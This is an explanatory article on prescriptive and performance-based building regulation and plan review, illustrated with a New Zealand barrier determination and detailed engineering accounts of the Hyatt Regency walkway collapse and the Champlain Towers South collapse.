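# Prescriptive Building Codes and Performance-Based Design Review: How Regulators Judge Ordinary and Novel Structures

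## Two ways to decide that a building is safe

Building regulation is the body of law under which a public authority decides whether an owner may put up a building and whether people may use it. This building authority, often a city or county department, approves designs, issues permits and inspects the work. It makes most of its decisions before construction starts, by comparing the designers' drawings and calculations with a building code.

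A building code can set prescriptive or performance requirements. A prescriptive requirement specifies how to build, for example by setting a minimum thickness, listing permitted materials, or requiring a particular structural system. A performance requirement specifies what the finished building must achieve and leaves the method to the designer. A reviewer can check a prescriptive requirement from a drawing with dimensions, but checking a performance requirement takes evidence that the building will perform as predicted, because it does not exist yet and the fire or earthquake it must survive may not come for decades.

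### One barrier, written both ways

American codes regulate balcony railings mostly by prescription. The code text published by the City of Pittsburg, California, requires a guard at least 42 inches (1067 mm) high, with no opening that a 4-inch (102 mm) sphere can pass through, so anyone can check compliance with a tape measure and a ball.

New Zealand's building code starts from what a barrier must do. Clause F4, which appears in the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *Acceptable Solutions and Verification Methods For New Zealand Building Code Clause F4* (2016), requires a barrier to be "of appropriate height", rigid enough, and strong enough for the foreseeable impact of people. It must stop people from falling through and, where young children are likely to be present, restrict the passage of children under six. The clause doesn't specify a height or gap size, but the same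 document later gives both in what New Zealand calls an acceptable solution. The general term is a deemed-to-satisfy solution, which is a published design that the authority must accept as meeting the performance requirement. For this barrier, the height is 1000 mm on the balcony of a house and 1100 mm in most other places, and the gaps must be too small for a 100 mm sphere to pass through wherever young children are likely to be present. A builder who follows these dimensions complies with the clause, but may instead try to show that a different design meets it.

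The two countries therefore end up with nearly the same railing, and both texts mix the two kinds of rule. New Zealand's performance clause includes a fixed measurement, requiring a barrier wherever people could fall 1 metre or more. The Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 51-54A-1015* has the usual American trigger, a drop of more than 30 inches, but then requires the guard to be "adequate in strength and attachment" and refers to the structural chapter for the loads. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop of American regulators and academics, describes the two kinds of rule as ends of a spectrum. Performance rules also range from loose to tight. A loose one might require a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, while a tight one might require it to keep them three feet from the track.

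People can disagree about whether a building meets a loosely worded requirement. New Zealand's national regulator, the Building Industry Authority, had to settle one such dispute in *Determination No. 2001/11* (2001), after a homeowner and the local authority disagreed over whether three barriers in one house would adequately restrict children. The published numbers also leave a gap. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment says its acceptable barriers will stop almost all children up to the age of three from climbing, but the clause covers children under six. The ministry explains that "restrict" does not mean that every child under six must fail to get over.

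### Demand, capacity and safety margin

For an engineer, "adequate strength" is a comparison of two numbers. Demand is the force that a part must carry, and capacity is the force at which it fails. The part is adequate when capacity exceeds demand by the required safety margin, an allowance for errors, variation and unforeseen loads:

capacity ≥ required factor × demand

In 2016 an engineering firm sketched a safety net to hang beside a harbour walkway at Mangonui, in the north of New Zealand. *Determination 2016/045* (2016), from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, records that the firm used a load of 2.2 kilonewtons (kN), for one person falling. Suppose, for illustration, that the weakest fixing in the net's support breaks at 4.4 kN and the required safety factor is 1.5. The fixing needs a capacity of 3.3 kN, so it passes. If two people fall in together, the load doubles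 to 4.4 kN and the required capacity rises to 6.6 kN. The fixing then fails the check, because its strength only equals the load.

Structural codes often split the safety margin, raising the expected load by one factor and cutting the calculated strength by another. Common American factors are 1.6 for the weight of people and 0.9 for the strength of steel. In the one-person check, the factored load is 3.52 kN and the reduced strength is 3.96 kN, so the design passes. In the two-person check, the load rises to 7.04 kN and the design fails.

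The steel is the same in both cases, but the judgement about how many people might fall at once has changed, and the designers at Mangonui had not yet settled that number. A safety margin can cover a poor weld, a small arithmetic error or a load somewhat above the forecast, but not an error larger than the margin itself. A reviewer who sees only the final ratio cannot tell whether it was calculated from the right demand.

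### From drawings to an occupied building

On an ordinary American project, a licensed engineer, called the engineer of record, signs the structural design and is legally responsible for it. To apply for a permit, the owner's team submits the documents listed in Section 107.1 of the 2024 International Building Code, the model code on which most American states and cities base their own. These are construction documents, a statement of special inspections, a soil report and other data. The code also requires a registered design professional to prepare the construction documents where state law calls for one, according to the text reproduced in *AIBD 2*, Butler's proposal to amend the section.

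The authority then carries out a plan check, its own examination of the drawings and calculations. The checker sends back comments, the designers answer or revise, and the authority issues the permit when the checker is satisfied.

Design continues after the building authority has checked the plans. The engineer's drawings show the main members, but for a connection they often give only a sketch or the forces it must carry. The steel fabricator or precast manufacturer then produces shop drawings, which show every plate, bolt and weld as the factory will make it. The engineer of record or the engineer's staff review these drawings, but the building authority often never sees them. A change at this stage can therefore alter the structure without the authority reviewing it.

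Inspectors from the authority visit the site at set points, such as before the contractor pours concrete over reinforcing steel. Specialist inspectors hired by the owner watch work such as welding. Both groups compare what they see with the approved drawings but do not redo the design, so a design error passes inspection if the contractor builds it as drawn. Once the building passes its final inspection, the authority allows people to occupy it.

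A plan checker typically has hours or days to review a design that took a team months. In that time, the checker can see whether the designer used the right edition of the code and the right wind, snow and earthquake loads, whether there are enough exits, and whether walls have the required fire rating. The checker can also follow a few important members through the calculations and ask about anything odd, but does not have time to rebuild the computer model or recalculate every connection. Even with unlimited time, the checker could not tell from drawings what the contractor will do. Prescriptive rules suit this kind of review very well because a competent person can check most of them by looking at the drawings and calculations.

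For harder questions, the 2024 code allows the building official to require a technical opinion from an engineer, laboratory or specialist. The owner pays for the opinion, and the official must approve whoever gives it. The official may also order tests when there is too little evidence of compliance. *2024 IBC Update*, a training course by Thomas, sets out the code's new provisions clause by clause.

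### How a design outside the rules gets in

No code lists every sound way to build, so American codes include a clause on "alternative materials, design and methods of construction". It allows a design that the code does not prescribe if the building official approves it. The official must find that the design complies with the intent of the code and is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes in quality, strength, effectiveness, durability and safety, including fire safety. Thomas notes that tests must also be large enough in scale to predict how the design will perform in actual use, and that an official who refuses an application must give reasons in writing.

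Under the model code, the official may also choose to require a peer review, in which engineers who did not produce the design examine it. It matters a good deal whether these reviewers report to the authority, the owner or the designer. Californian cities have made peer review a regular part of approval for some tall buildings.

A design of this kind is often performance-based, meaning that the designer justifies it by analysis or tests against stated performance goals instead of by compliance with prescriptive requirements. The 2024 code added a route for designs that comply with the International Code Council's separate performance code, but excluded structural materials and structural designs from that route. The Washington State Building Code Council's *Alternative Materials, Design, and Methods of Construction and Equipment* (2024), a proposed amendment to the state's fire code, would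 delete the reference to the performance code because Washington does not adopt it. Approval of an unusual structure under this clause therefore still depends on whether one official judges it equivalent to what the code prescribes. The official needs something in the code to compare it with, and a new kind of structural system, unlike a new kind of fire door, may have no counterpart there.

In countries with performance codes, a designer can offer an alternative solution, a design that departs from the published solutions, but must show that it meets the performance requirement itself. The net proposed for a walkway at Mangonui is a small example. The walkway runs for 168 metres about 2 metres above the sea bed. The district council, which was both its owner and the building authority, approved a steel railing in 2007, then removed it from the plans in 2009 against the technical advice of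 its own officers. When new staff wanted a barrier, residents objected to losing the view, and the council asked the ministry whether a horizontal net would be enough instead.

John Gardiner, the ministry's official, assessed the net against each requirement of clause F4. The net would hang 700 mm below the deck and sag another 200 mm under impact, so nobody could fall a full metre. It would extend 2 metres out, which he thought was enough for an accidental fall, partly because an earlier decision had accepted a 1200 mm landing below a lower deck. He called "appropriate height" a moot point for something lying flat. He accepted that small children might see the net as a toy, but said adults would be with them. His only comment on strength was that there was no evidence that the net would not be appropriately engineered. He found that the net complied "in principle".

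This reasoning relies mostly on the one-metre figure. It holds up well where the clause supplies a number and less well elsewhere. Calculation could have settled the question of strength, but the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment in effect gave the designers credit for work they had not yet done. That may be harmless for a net over a beach, with detailed design still to come, but it would be a serious matter in the review of a tower.

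### How codes came to take these forms

Regulating buildings by result is a very old idea. The Babylonian laws of Hammurabi, from about 1750 BC, required a builder to "make the walls solid" and imposed the death penalty if the house collapsed and killed its owner. This was a performance requirement with no advance review. The builder chose the method, and the authorities judged only whether the house stood.

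Modern building codes developed city by city as prescriptive rules. Isaacs (2017), in *A code based on scientific data*, recounts that a United States Senate committee complained in 1921 that the country's codes were based on compromise instead of scientific data, differed from place to place and often added cost without making buildings more useful or durable. A quarter of American cities with more than 5,000 people had no code or no inspector. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, appointed a committee of engineers, architects and officials, which sent out over 1,000 copies of a draft and published recommended requirements for small houses in July 1922. Isaacs describes them as the first nationally developed American building code. Most of the requirements specified how to build, for example with wall studs at least 2 by 4 inches and no more than 16 inches apart. They contributed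 to the Uniform Building Code of 1927, which west coast officials prepared, and later to two other regional codes. The three regional codes merged into the International Building Code in the late 1990s.

The move toward performance-based codes began in the late 1970s, when a committee of the Nordic countries outlined a new model for building regulation. As Meacham, Visscher and colleagues describe it in *Innovations in Building Regulation and Control for Advancing Sustainability in Buildings (I)*, a code starts from policy goals, derives functional requirements from them and then, ideally, sets measurable criteria. The model also includes methods of verification and examples of deemed-to-satisfy solutions. England and Wales rewrote their regulations as functional requirements in 1985, and New Zealand adopted a performance code in 1992. New Zealand's earlier system was easy to enforce, but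 according to a note beside Isaacs's article, many people thought the "cookbook" stifled innovation and new materials.

### When performance rules can work

That complaint is the main argument for performance requirements. A prescriptive code reflects what its drafters knew, and it keeps requiring the same practice until a committee amends it. If a rule specifies only the result, a designer can use a new material as soon as there is evidence for it, and can look for the cheapest way to reach the same level of safety. A performance rule can also cover hazards that the drafters of a prescriptive code did not anticipate. Several people at the 2002 workshop thought performance standards were preferable in the vast majority of situations.

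Coglianese and colleagues attach conditions to this, mainly that the regulator can specify, measure and monitor performance. Regulators can do so for a factory chimney's emissions, because an instrument in the stack measures them continuously. They can't do the same for rare catastrophes. Nobody can observe how a finished building performs in the worst earthquake it should survive until that earthquake happens, so the regulator has to judge a prediction.

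The journal version of the report, *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003), discusses the weaknesses of predictions in more detail. A model cannot cover every scenario. It contains value judgements, such as how hot a burning building may become, and assumptions about behaviour, such as what people do when they hear an alarm. Buildings also deteriorate and change use, and a sprinkler system that suited the original occupants may not suit the next ones. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm presents its model in a favourable light despite problems that a disinterested examiner would have found. Such examiners become scarce as the analysis grows more complex, so the agency relies on outside experts or accepts the applicant's analysis too readily.

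Small firms may lack the means to work out their own method of compliance and prefer a rule that tells them what to do. Governments and trade bodies respond with codes of practice, which firms may come to treat as binding, so that the codes function as prescriptive rules.

There was no systematic evidence that performance rules work better in practice. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead searched the literature and asked the workshop's participants, colleagues and an international mailing list for systematic studies comparing performance standards with prescriptive ones, but found none. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still judged the reasons for preferring performance rules to be "largely theoretical and conjectural".

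His summary of that argument, The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, gives examples of how such standards can fail. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, although those limits were numerical and came with a test. Medicine bottles that met a standard for child resistance were so hard to open that adults left the caps off, which put children at risk again. In the bottle case, regulators measured one goal and overlooked another, which also happens with buildings. Meacham and colleagues list fire hazards from combustible insulation that designers chose to save energy, and moisture damage in airtight walls, with New Zealand's leaky homes as their main cautionary example.

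Without those comparisons, neither approach has been proven safer. Some at the workshop called prescription a "fig leaf" because the level of safety that a traditional rule provides may be unknown and may never have been examined. The workshop advised that prescriptive standards might be preferable where the stakes are high and existing technology is known to work well. A building official can easily apply that advice to a conventional block of flats, but it offers little help with a structure that has no track record, where the stakes may be just as high.

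## The Hyatt Regency walkways, Kansas City, 1981

The Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, was a conventional building under a prescriptive code, but it contained one small joint that the code's steel rules did not provide for. The hotel had a 40-storey tower and a block of ballrooms and restaurants, with a lobby about 50 feet high between them. Three walkways crossed the lobby at the second, third and fourth floors. On July 17, 1981, about a year after the hotel opened, 1,500 to 2,000 people had gathered there for a dance. At about 7:05 p.m., the fourth-floor walkway fell onto the second-floor walkway directly beneath it, and both fell onto the crowd.

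The mayor asked the National Bureau of Standards, the federal government's measurement laboratory, to find the cause. The bureau's *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) reports 113 dead and 186 injured, more than in any earlier structural collapse in the United States. NIST's *Walkway Collapse Kansas City Missouri 1981* (2011), a summary by the bureau's successor, gives the same figures. Smith's opinion in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the ruling that later settled the case over the engineers' licences, gives 114 dead.

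### How the walkways hung from the roof

Each walkway was a concrete deck on two lines of steel beams, in four spans of about 30 feet each. The outer ends rested on the buildings at either side. At each of the three joints between spans, a steel box beam ran across the walkway. A rod 1¼ inches thick held up each end of this beam.

The fabricator made each box beam from two 8-inch channels, steel bars with a C-shaped cross-section. A channel has a vertical wall, called the web, and two horizontal lips, called flanges. The fabricator welded the two channels face to face along the edges of their flanges to form a hollow box. The rod passed vertically through this box on the line of the weld, and a nut and washer underneath held the beam up.

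This put the load in a weak place. A channel resists vertical load mainly through its web, but the nut pushed upward at the middle of the box, where the flanges were only about 3/16 inch thick, so the force had to bend the flanges before it reached the webs. Engineers usually handle a concentrated force like this by adding stiffeners, which are plates that brace the web, or a bearing plate that spreads the force, but the Hyatt connections had neither. *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* (Bernhardt, 2016) reports that the weld split, the flanges bent upward, and the nut pulled through the beam.

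The drawings the city approved showed continuous rods. Each rod ran from the roof through a fourth-floor box beam to the second-floor box beam below, with a nut under each beam. In this design, the rods carried the second-floor walkway's weight to the roof without loading the fourth-floor beams, so the nuts under those beams supported only the fourth-floor walkway.

The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, proposed replacing each continuous rod with two shorter ones. The upper rod ran from the roof and ended under the fourth-floor beam. The lower rod hung from the same beam, 4 inches further in, and held up the second-floor walkway. The second-floor walkway's weight now passed through the lower rod into the fourth-floor beam, so the nut under that beam on the upper rod had to hold up both walkways.

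It is like two people hanging from one rope. If both grip the rope, each supports only their own weight. If the lower person hangs from the upper person's legs instead, the rope carries the same total weight, but the upper person's hands must support both people.

### The hanger-rod calculation

The figures in the report are in kips, where one kip is 1,000 pounds or about 4.4 kN. From the drawings, a fourth-floor span weighed about 16.5 kips. The design load for people was 100 pounds per square foot, which adds 24.1 kips on an inner span, so the total is about 40.6 kips. Each box beam carries half of the span on either side of it, which comes to one span, and shares that between two rods:

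load on one connection, continuous rod = 40.6 ÷ 2 = 20.3 kips

With two rods, the fourth-floor connection carries the second-floor walkway as well, and the bureau put its design load at 40.7 kips. The steel rules also required a safety margin. The lowest factor that could apply to any part of this connection was 1.67, so the connection should not have failed below these loads:

continuous rod: 1.67 × 20.3 = 33.9 kips

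two rods: 1.67 × 40.7 = 68 kips

| | Continuous rod, as first drawn | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load on a fourth-floor connection | 20.3 kips | 40.7 kips |
| Capacity expected under the code | 33.9 kips | 68 kips |
| Average capacity from tests | 20.5 kips | 18.6 kips |
| Tested capacity as a share of expected capacity | 60% | 27% |

The report's best-known figure, 31 percent, measures load, though people often misread it. The most heavily loaded connection carried an estimated 21.4 kips when the walkways fell, which is 31 percent of the 68 kips that a connection meeting the code should have withstood. The report's other well-known figure, about 60 percent, measures the capacity of the connection as first drawn, 20.5 kips out of 33.9. The comparable figure for the connection as built is about 27 percent, or 18.6 kips out of 68. Even Smith confused load with capacity, in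 a footnote giving 31 percent as the capacity of the finished connection.

The report also expresses the same 21.4 kips as 53 percent of the design load, which was 40.7 kips before any safety factor. The walkways therefore collapsed under about half the load the code required designers to assume.

### Weighing the debris and counting the crowd

The bureau's engineers reached Kansas City four days after the collapse. At first, a court order limited them to looking, measuring and taking photographs. Later orders allowed them to weigh the fallen spans and remove pieces for testing.

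They obtained weights for seven of the eight fallen spans, corrected for missing material, and estimated the eighth from the others. Before the collapse, a span had weighed 17.75 kips on average, about 8 percent more than the weight calculated from the drawings. Some of the extra weight came from a layer of sand and cement that the builders had spread to level the decks, because the spans sagged about half an inch under their own weight.

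The crowd was harder to estimate. Witnesses quoted in newspapers put 40 or 50 people on the fourth-floor walkway and up to 100 on the second. A local television crew's tape, filmed a few minutes before the collapse, showed about 40 people on the second-floor walkway. The fourth-floor walkway was harder to reach and probably emptier, so the engineers settled on a total of 63 people on the two walkways as a credible upper limit. They assumed an average weight of 159 pounds and placed most people at the east railing, which had the best view of the dancing. On these assumptions, the crowd accounted for only 2.5 of the 21.4 kips on the most heavily loaded connection, and the weight of the walkways accounted for the other 18.9.

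There was at least one report of people dancing on the walkways, so the engineers checked whether rhythmic movement could have caused the collapse. They found that a recording of the music matched about 1.1 steps per second, far below the roughly 7 vibrations per second at which the walkways would naturally bounce. Even someone dropping hard onto their heels beside a rod would have added only about 1 percent to the load.

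To measure capacity, the engineers built copies of the box beams and loaded them through rods until they failed. Strength rose in proportion to the area of the weld, so they measured the welds on the fallen beams to estimate the strength of each connection. The estimates ranged from 18.2 to 19.3 kips. They also tested connections made with beam pieces, nuts and washers from the debris, and the three results were in or near the upper part of the predicted range.

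At two of the six connections, the average predicted strength was below the weight of the walkways alone, yet the walkways had stood for a year. The real connections were probably slightly stronger than the copies because their webs were slightly thicker. An error of one or two kips matters for explaining why the walkways fell that evening and not earlier, but it is small compared with the required capacity of 68 kips.

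The steel met its standard. The welds along the box beams were shallower than the welding code required, but small additional welds inside the beams made up for this. The bureau concluded that neither materials nor workmanship had played a significant role in the collapse. The bent rods and beams indicated that the first failure was at the east end of the middle box beam on the fourth floor. The other connections had no reserve strength, so they failed after the first one did.

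### Was the original design sound?

The walkways as first drawn would have survived the crowd on the night of the collapse, so the usual short account, in which an engineer designed a sound walkway and a fabricator ruined it by changing the rods, is partly right. The highest load that night on a second-floor connection, which carried only one walkway, was 11.5 kips. A connection with a continuous rod could hold about 20.5 kips.

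The original connection would still have broken the code, because its capacity was almost equal to its design load. Its safety factor was about 1.01, and the code required at least 1.67. A full crowd could have brought it close to failure. The third-floor walkway is good evidence of this, because it hung separately from the roof and the change did not affect it. It was wider and heavier than the others, and its connections had only about 53 percent of the expected capacity. It stayed up on July 17, but the licensing case later established that it had a "high probability" of failing during the life of the building.

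The rods were also too weak, and this fault was much easier to find because the check takes one line of arithmetic. The steel rules allowed a rod of this size and grade to carry 21.3 kips. The upper part of each rod had to carry both walkways, or 40.7 kips, whether the rod was continuous or not. The allowable load includes a safety margin, which kept the rods from breaking. Bernhardt notes that the high-strength steel the designers had intended would have raised the allowable load only to 34.9 kips. An earlier version of the design had rods 1¾ inches thick, which would have passed the check.

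Kansas City had adopted the 1976 Uniform Building Code with minor changes. The code's steel provisions came from an American Institute of Steel Construction specification, which limited the stress that a concentrated load could produce in a beam's web and called for stiffeners where needed. These rules assumed that the load acted in line with the web, but in the Hyatt's box-beam connection it acted on the edges of the flanges, well to the side of both webs. The institute's manual, from which designers took standard connections, did not include this detail either.

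A designer who applied the written formulas would therefore have learned little about whether the connection was safe. The bureau concluded that nobody could be reasonably certain of the connection's capacity without test results or a proven method of analysis. The designers needed to treat this joint as a novel structure, even though everything around it was ordinary, but there is no sign that anyone did.

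The code required enough strength. A connection that met it would have held more than three times the load of July 17. But the code's provisions gave no ready-made way to calculate the strength of this joint, and they depended on an engineer noticing that the method was missing.

### The checks that the connection passed

Kansas City's Codes Administration Office reviewed the design in March 1978. The bureau obtained two city documents about the walkway review, six pages of handwritten notes and a summary of a meeting with the architects. Both record that the reviewers raised the issue of the steel's fire endurance and that the architects agreed to enclose the steel in gypsum board. A plan check is good at finding this kind of fault. The board added about 2.3 kips, or 13 percent, to the weight of a typical span. The structural drawings of the walkways predated the agreement by a few days,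 and the investigators could not tell whether the engineers had adjusted the structure for the extra weight.

No surviving record explains why the city passed the connection. The engineer's preliminary sketches had included loads, but the final drawings omitted some of them, so a checker with only the drawings would have had to work out the loads and then analyse a joint that was not in the manual. The mayor's office could not find the original structural calculations, so it is unclear what else the checker had. A checker could have caught the weak rods but not the change to two rods, which first appeared on shop drawings in January and February 1979, after the city's review. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped those drawings.

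The structural engineering firm was G.C.E. International. Its president, Jack Gillum, was the engineer of record and sealed the drawings, while Daniel Duncan ran the project day to day. By local custom, an engineer could leave the design of many steel connections to the fabricator, which had its own engineers. In this practice, called delegated connection design, the engineer shows by how he draws a connection that the fabricator is to design it, and gives the fabricator the loads the connection must carry.

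Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design the box-beam connections. His drawings did not show this and looked like finished designs. Smith agreed with the licensing tribunal that Havens had reasonably read them that way. Each firm thought the other had done the work, so nobody designed the connections.

Staff changes made the misunderstanding more likely. Bernhardt's account of this draws on *Chronology and Context of the Hyatt Regency Collapse* (2000), in which Gregory Luth set out facts that litigation had kept out of public view. The first project engineer and the senior designer left the firm early in the design. Havens passed its incomplete shop drawings to an outside detailing firm. The connection appeared on the drawings without any request for a design check, so the detailing firm assumed that somebody had already designed it. The project was also on a "fast track", with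 construction often running ahead of design.

The sources differ on how Duncan handled the change to two rods. In Bernhardt's account, he approved it conditionally and the firm asked for a formal request, which Havens never sent. According to the ruling, he simply approved it, then assured one of the architects that the new arrangement was structurally sound. Duncan's lawyers argued that this conversation had been about appearance, but the court did not accept that. Duncan also testified that he had calculated the shear in the web, though the firm's files contained no such calculation. In both accounts, the review of the shop drawings was the last chance to examine the change on paper.

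A technician at G.C.E. checked the sizes and materials on those drawings against the design. He asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and about the change from one rod to two. Duncan answered that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". He was right about the rods, since the loads in the upper and lower lengths did not change, but the load on the fourth-floor connection doubled. Bernhardt reports that Duncan answered the question about the rods' strength from memory. If he had looked it up, he would have gone back to the load on the rods, and perhaps then considered the nut underneath.

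The firm's own procedures required a detailed check of any connection that went beyond the manual, but Duncan did not do one. He also skipped the normal practice of sketching the assembled joint to see how the parts fitted together. The contractor's and architect's stamps added little protection here, because the design team relied on G.C.E. for all structural engineering. None of the three firms that stamped the drawing had checked the strength of the connection, though a reader who saw the stamps might have assumed that all three had.

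Site inspection also failed to catch the problem. The owner's testing company reported in August 1979 that it could not reach the walkway connections to check their bolts. According to the architect's log for October 30, fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by a team inspecting the atrium connections, but the log does not include the comment. The finished steel generally matched the shop drawings, so an inspector comparing the two would have found little wrong.

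The clearest opportunity came when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction. The cause was poor workmanship, but while investigating the collapse G.C.E. found errors in its own drawings and in its review of shop drawings, in parts of the atrium other than the walkways. The owner and architect then paid the firm extra to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to personally look at every connection in the hotel. The firm's report stated that it had checked the suspended bridges and "found them to be satisfactory", but it had checked only the roof steel. Somebody brought up the grade of the rods again during this work, according to Bernhardt, and again nobody followed it up.

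This time the owner asked the right question in plain terms, but asked the firm whose work was in doubt. An outside engineer would have had to calculate the loads afresh. Peer review can fail, as it did for the Miami bridge that collapsed in 2018, but at the Hyatt nobody independent of the design had the job of recalculating the connection.

### Licences, connections and inspection

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in February 1984. A state tribunal heard evidence for 27 days and issued a 442-page decision that found the engineers grossly negligent. It defined gross negligence as conduct that shows conscious indifference to a professional duty. The board revoked the licences of Duncan, Gillum and the firm. The courts upheld the revocations in 1988, although Smith reversed one finding against Gillum, about the atrium check, because the board's complaint had not included it. A grand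 jury found no evidence of a crime. The victims and their families received more than $100 million in damages.

As Structure magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* recounts, the engineers argued that no single shortcoming amounted to gross negligence, but the court judged the series of failures as a whole. It observed that the faults in the original drawings might not have been critical if someone had reviewed the shop drawings properly.

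The engineers relied mainly on industry custom in their defence. Gillum testified that he could not be responsible for drawings by a fabricator's staff, whom he had no authority to direct. His position had some basis, since fabricators did design connections and Havens employed engineers who could have designed this one. But Missouri law made an engineer who sealed any plans responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaimed particular documents in writing, and Gillum had disclaimed nothing. The court held that custom could not override the statute. An engineer could let a fabricator design a connection but remained responsible for whether it was adequate. The ruling applied only in Missouri, though Smith cited cases from five other states to show that it was not unusual for a seal to carry such responsibility.

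This settled who would be responsible for a bad connection, but it did not ensure that anyone would check it. Bernhardt recommends that a qualified engineer design every connection at some point in the process, that firms check details formally rather than by sampling, and that even small changes go through a procedure that forces people to think about them. He also warns engineers not to rely on city building departments to find their errors. The Hyatt record supports this warning, as does the record of Champlain Towers South in Florida, which stood for forty years after its city approved a design that fell short of the code.

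Inspection rules changed too. In 1984 a House of Representatives committee, in a report prompted partly by the Hyatt collapse, suggested that building codes require structural inspection of critical components. Chapter 17 of the International Building Code now requires it. Such inspections can catch a missing bolt or a poor weld, but the two rods at the Hyatt matched the shop drawings. Gillum's firm had asked three times for a structural engineer on site during construction, and Bernhardt thinks one might have noticed the detail. To do so, the engineer would have had to question the approved drawings as well as check the steel.

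## Champlain Towers South, Surfside, 1981 to 2021

Champlain Towers South was an ordinary block of flats in Surfside, a town on the Atlantic coast in Miami-Dade County, Florida. It dated from 1981 and had 136 units on 12 storeys, with a penthouse on top. South of the tower, a pool deck and a parking deck at street level formed the roof of a basement garage. Shortly after 1 a.m. on June 24, 2021, with no storm or explosion, these decks fell into the garage. At 1:22 a.m. the middle and east parts of the tower collapsed, and 98 people died.

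The building was a flat plate, a common structure in which concrete slabs sit directly on columns, mostly without beams. Unlike the box-beam connection at the Hyatt, the joint between a slab and a column had its own formula in the code, so anyone who doubted the pool deck in 1981 could have checked it with a calculator in a few minutes.

### How a column punches through a slab

In a punching shear failure, a slab breaks away around a column and slides down, leaving the column standing through a hole. The weight on the slab pushes it down while the column pushes up, so the slab bends over the column. Cracks open in the slab's top surface and run diagonally down toward the column. Steel bars near the top of the slab hold the cracks closed, but if the load keeps growing, one crack widens until its two faces no longer grip each other and the slab breaks away.

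The 1979 South Florida Building Code applied to the project, along with ACI 318-77, the American Concrete Institute's 1977 standard for concrete structures. Fadden and Klein (2023), in *Champlain Towers South WJE Collapse Investigation*, give the standard's formula for the strength of a slab around a column:

Vc = 4 × √f′c × b₀ × d

Here f′c is the strength of the concrete in pounds per square inch (psi), and d is the effective depth, measured from the bottom of the slab up to the top layer of steel. The perimeter b₀ is the length of an imaginary line around the column, at a distance of d/2 from its faces. A larger d or a wider column increases the area a crack must break through, so the slab can carry more.

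The following calculation is illustrative, using the dimensions on the drawings for a column called K-13.1, after the grid lines that cross there. The column measured 16 by 12 inches and the slab was 9.5 inches thick, with 4,000 psi concrete and an effective depth of 8.125 inches:

b₀ = 2 × (16 + 8.125) + 2 × (12 + 8.125) = 88.5 inches

Vc = 4 × √4,000 × 88.5 × 8.125 ≈ 182,000 pounds, or 182 kips

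The standard multiplied calculated shear strength by 0.85, which leaves 155 kips. Fadden and Klein report the same capacity and a demand of 266 kips, including the code's load factors. The ratio of demand to capacity is therefore 1.72, and the code allowed no more than 1.

The demand is less certain than the capacity because it includes a layer of concrete topping that was on the deck from the start but did not appear on the structural drawings. Fadden, Iodice and Klein (2025), in *The Champlain Towers South Collapse*, assume that the designer must have known about it. This assumption makes little difference to the result, because the topping was about 2 inches thick where engineers later drilled a core, and the demand would have had to fall by more than 40 percent for the connection to pass.

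All three work for Wiss, Janney, Elstner Associates, an engineering firm hired by insurers and by the court-appointed receiver for the condominium association. One of the firm's tasks was to help defend the association against lawsuits, which gave the firm a motive to blame the design more than the upkeep. However, federal investigators reached the same conclusion about the weakness of the deck.

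### Three weeks in June

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its investigation within days of the collapse. Its team examined two dozen ways the failure could have started. The team took almost five years to settle on one, and as late as June 2025 it had not ruled out that the failure began in the tower. NIST (2026) released the technical findings on June 22, 2026, with a video transcribed in NIST's *Video Transcript* (2026).

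The team concluded that the connection at K-13.1 most likely failed in early June 2021. Nobody saw it happen, but a photograph from that time shows a long crack in a planter wall near the column, and one taken 14 months earlier shows no such damage. A nearby gate had jammed because one side had dropped less than half an inch. K-13.1 also had one of the lowest calculated margins in the deck.

About a week before the collapse, the gate jammed again, this time with a drop of about an inch. Leaks elsewhere in the garage ceiling dried up, and water began to run down all four faces of the next column, L-13.1. The investigators took this as a sign that the slab's connection to that column had also punched. The slab around the two columns probably sank by an inch or two, but the surrounding deck held it up, partly by bending and partly by wedging it like a very flat arch. Neighbouring columns took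 on load that K-13.1 and L-13.1 had carried, and their connections had little spare strength.

Those connections gave way on June 24. The last car entered the garage about nine minutes before the tower fell, and nobody in the garage noticed a fallen slab. The first emergency call from the building came at 1:16 a.m. from someone who thought there had been an earthquake. Witnesses then saw the deck collapse one bay at a time from south to north. Its southern edge slipped off the supporting wall, and the sagging slab pulled away from the tower at the other end.

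NIST's investigators say the disastrous part of the collapse would not have happened if the failure had stopped there. But as the deck tore free, it ripped concrete and steel out of two joints at the foot of the tower, where columns carried 13 storeys. The floor concrete in these joints had a design strength of 4,000 psi, compared with 6,000 psi for the columns above and below. The joints also had almost no ties, the steel hoops that keep a column's vertical bars from buckling outward.

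A university laboratory tested this explanation by building two full-size copies of the joint, loading the column with 650,000 pounds and breaking the deck away. The joint lost strength and the column began to drop. At Surfside, the damaged joints seem to have held for several minutes before crushing. The middle of the tower then collapsed and pulled the east part sideways until its lower columns failed. The collapse stopped at the west part, where a concrete wall held along some of the boundary. Along the rest of the boundary, the slabs tore apart before they could pull down the next columns.

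The order in which the deck connections failed is less certain. The team says other sequences would also fit the evidence, but every version starts with the same two columns.

### The causes, in NIST's order

NIST puts the original design first. A structural design firm it hired checked the building against the codes of its time and found that connections and slabs across the pool deck were too weak. In some places the design provided less than half of the required strength. In its presentations, NIST rates each weak spot as moderate or severe but doesn't give its ratio, so the 1.72 for K-13.1 comes from Fadden and Klein. *NCST Investigation of the Champlain Towers South Collapse* (Bell, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) does identify the grid line through K-13.1 as one of two with especially high ratios.

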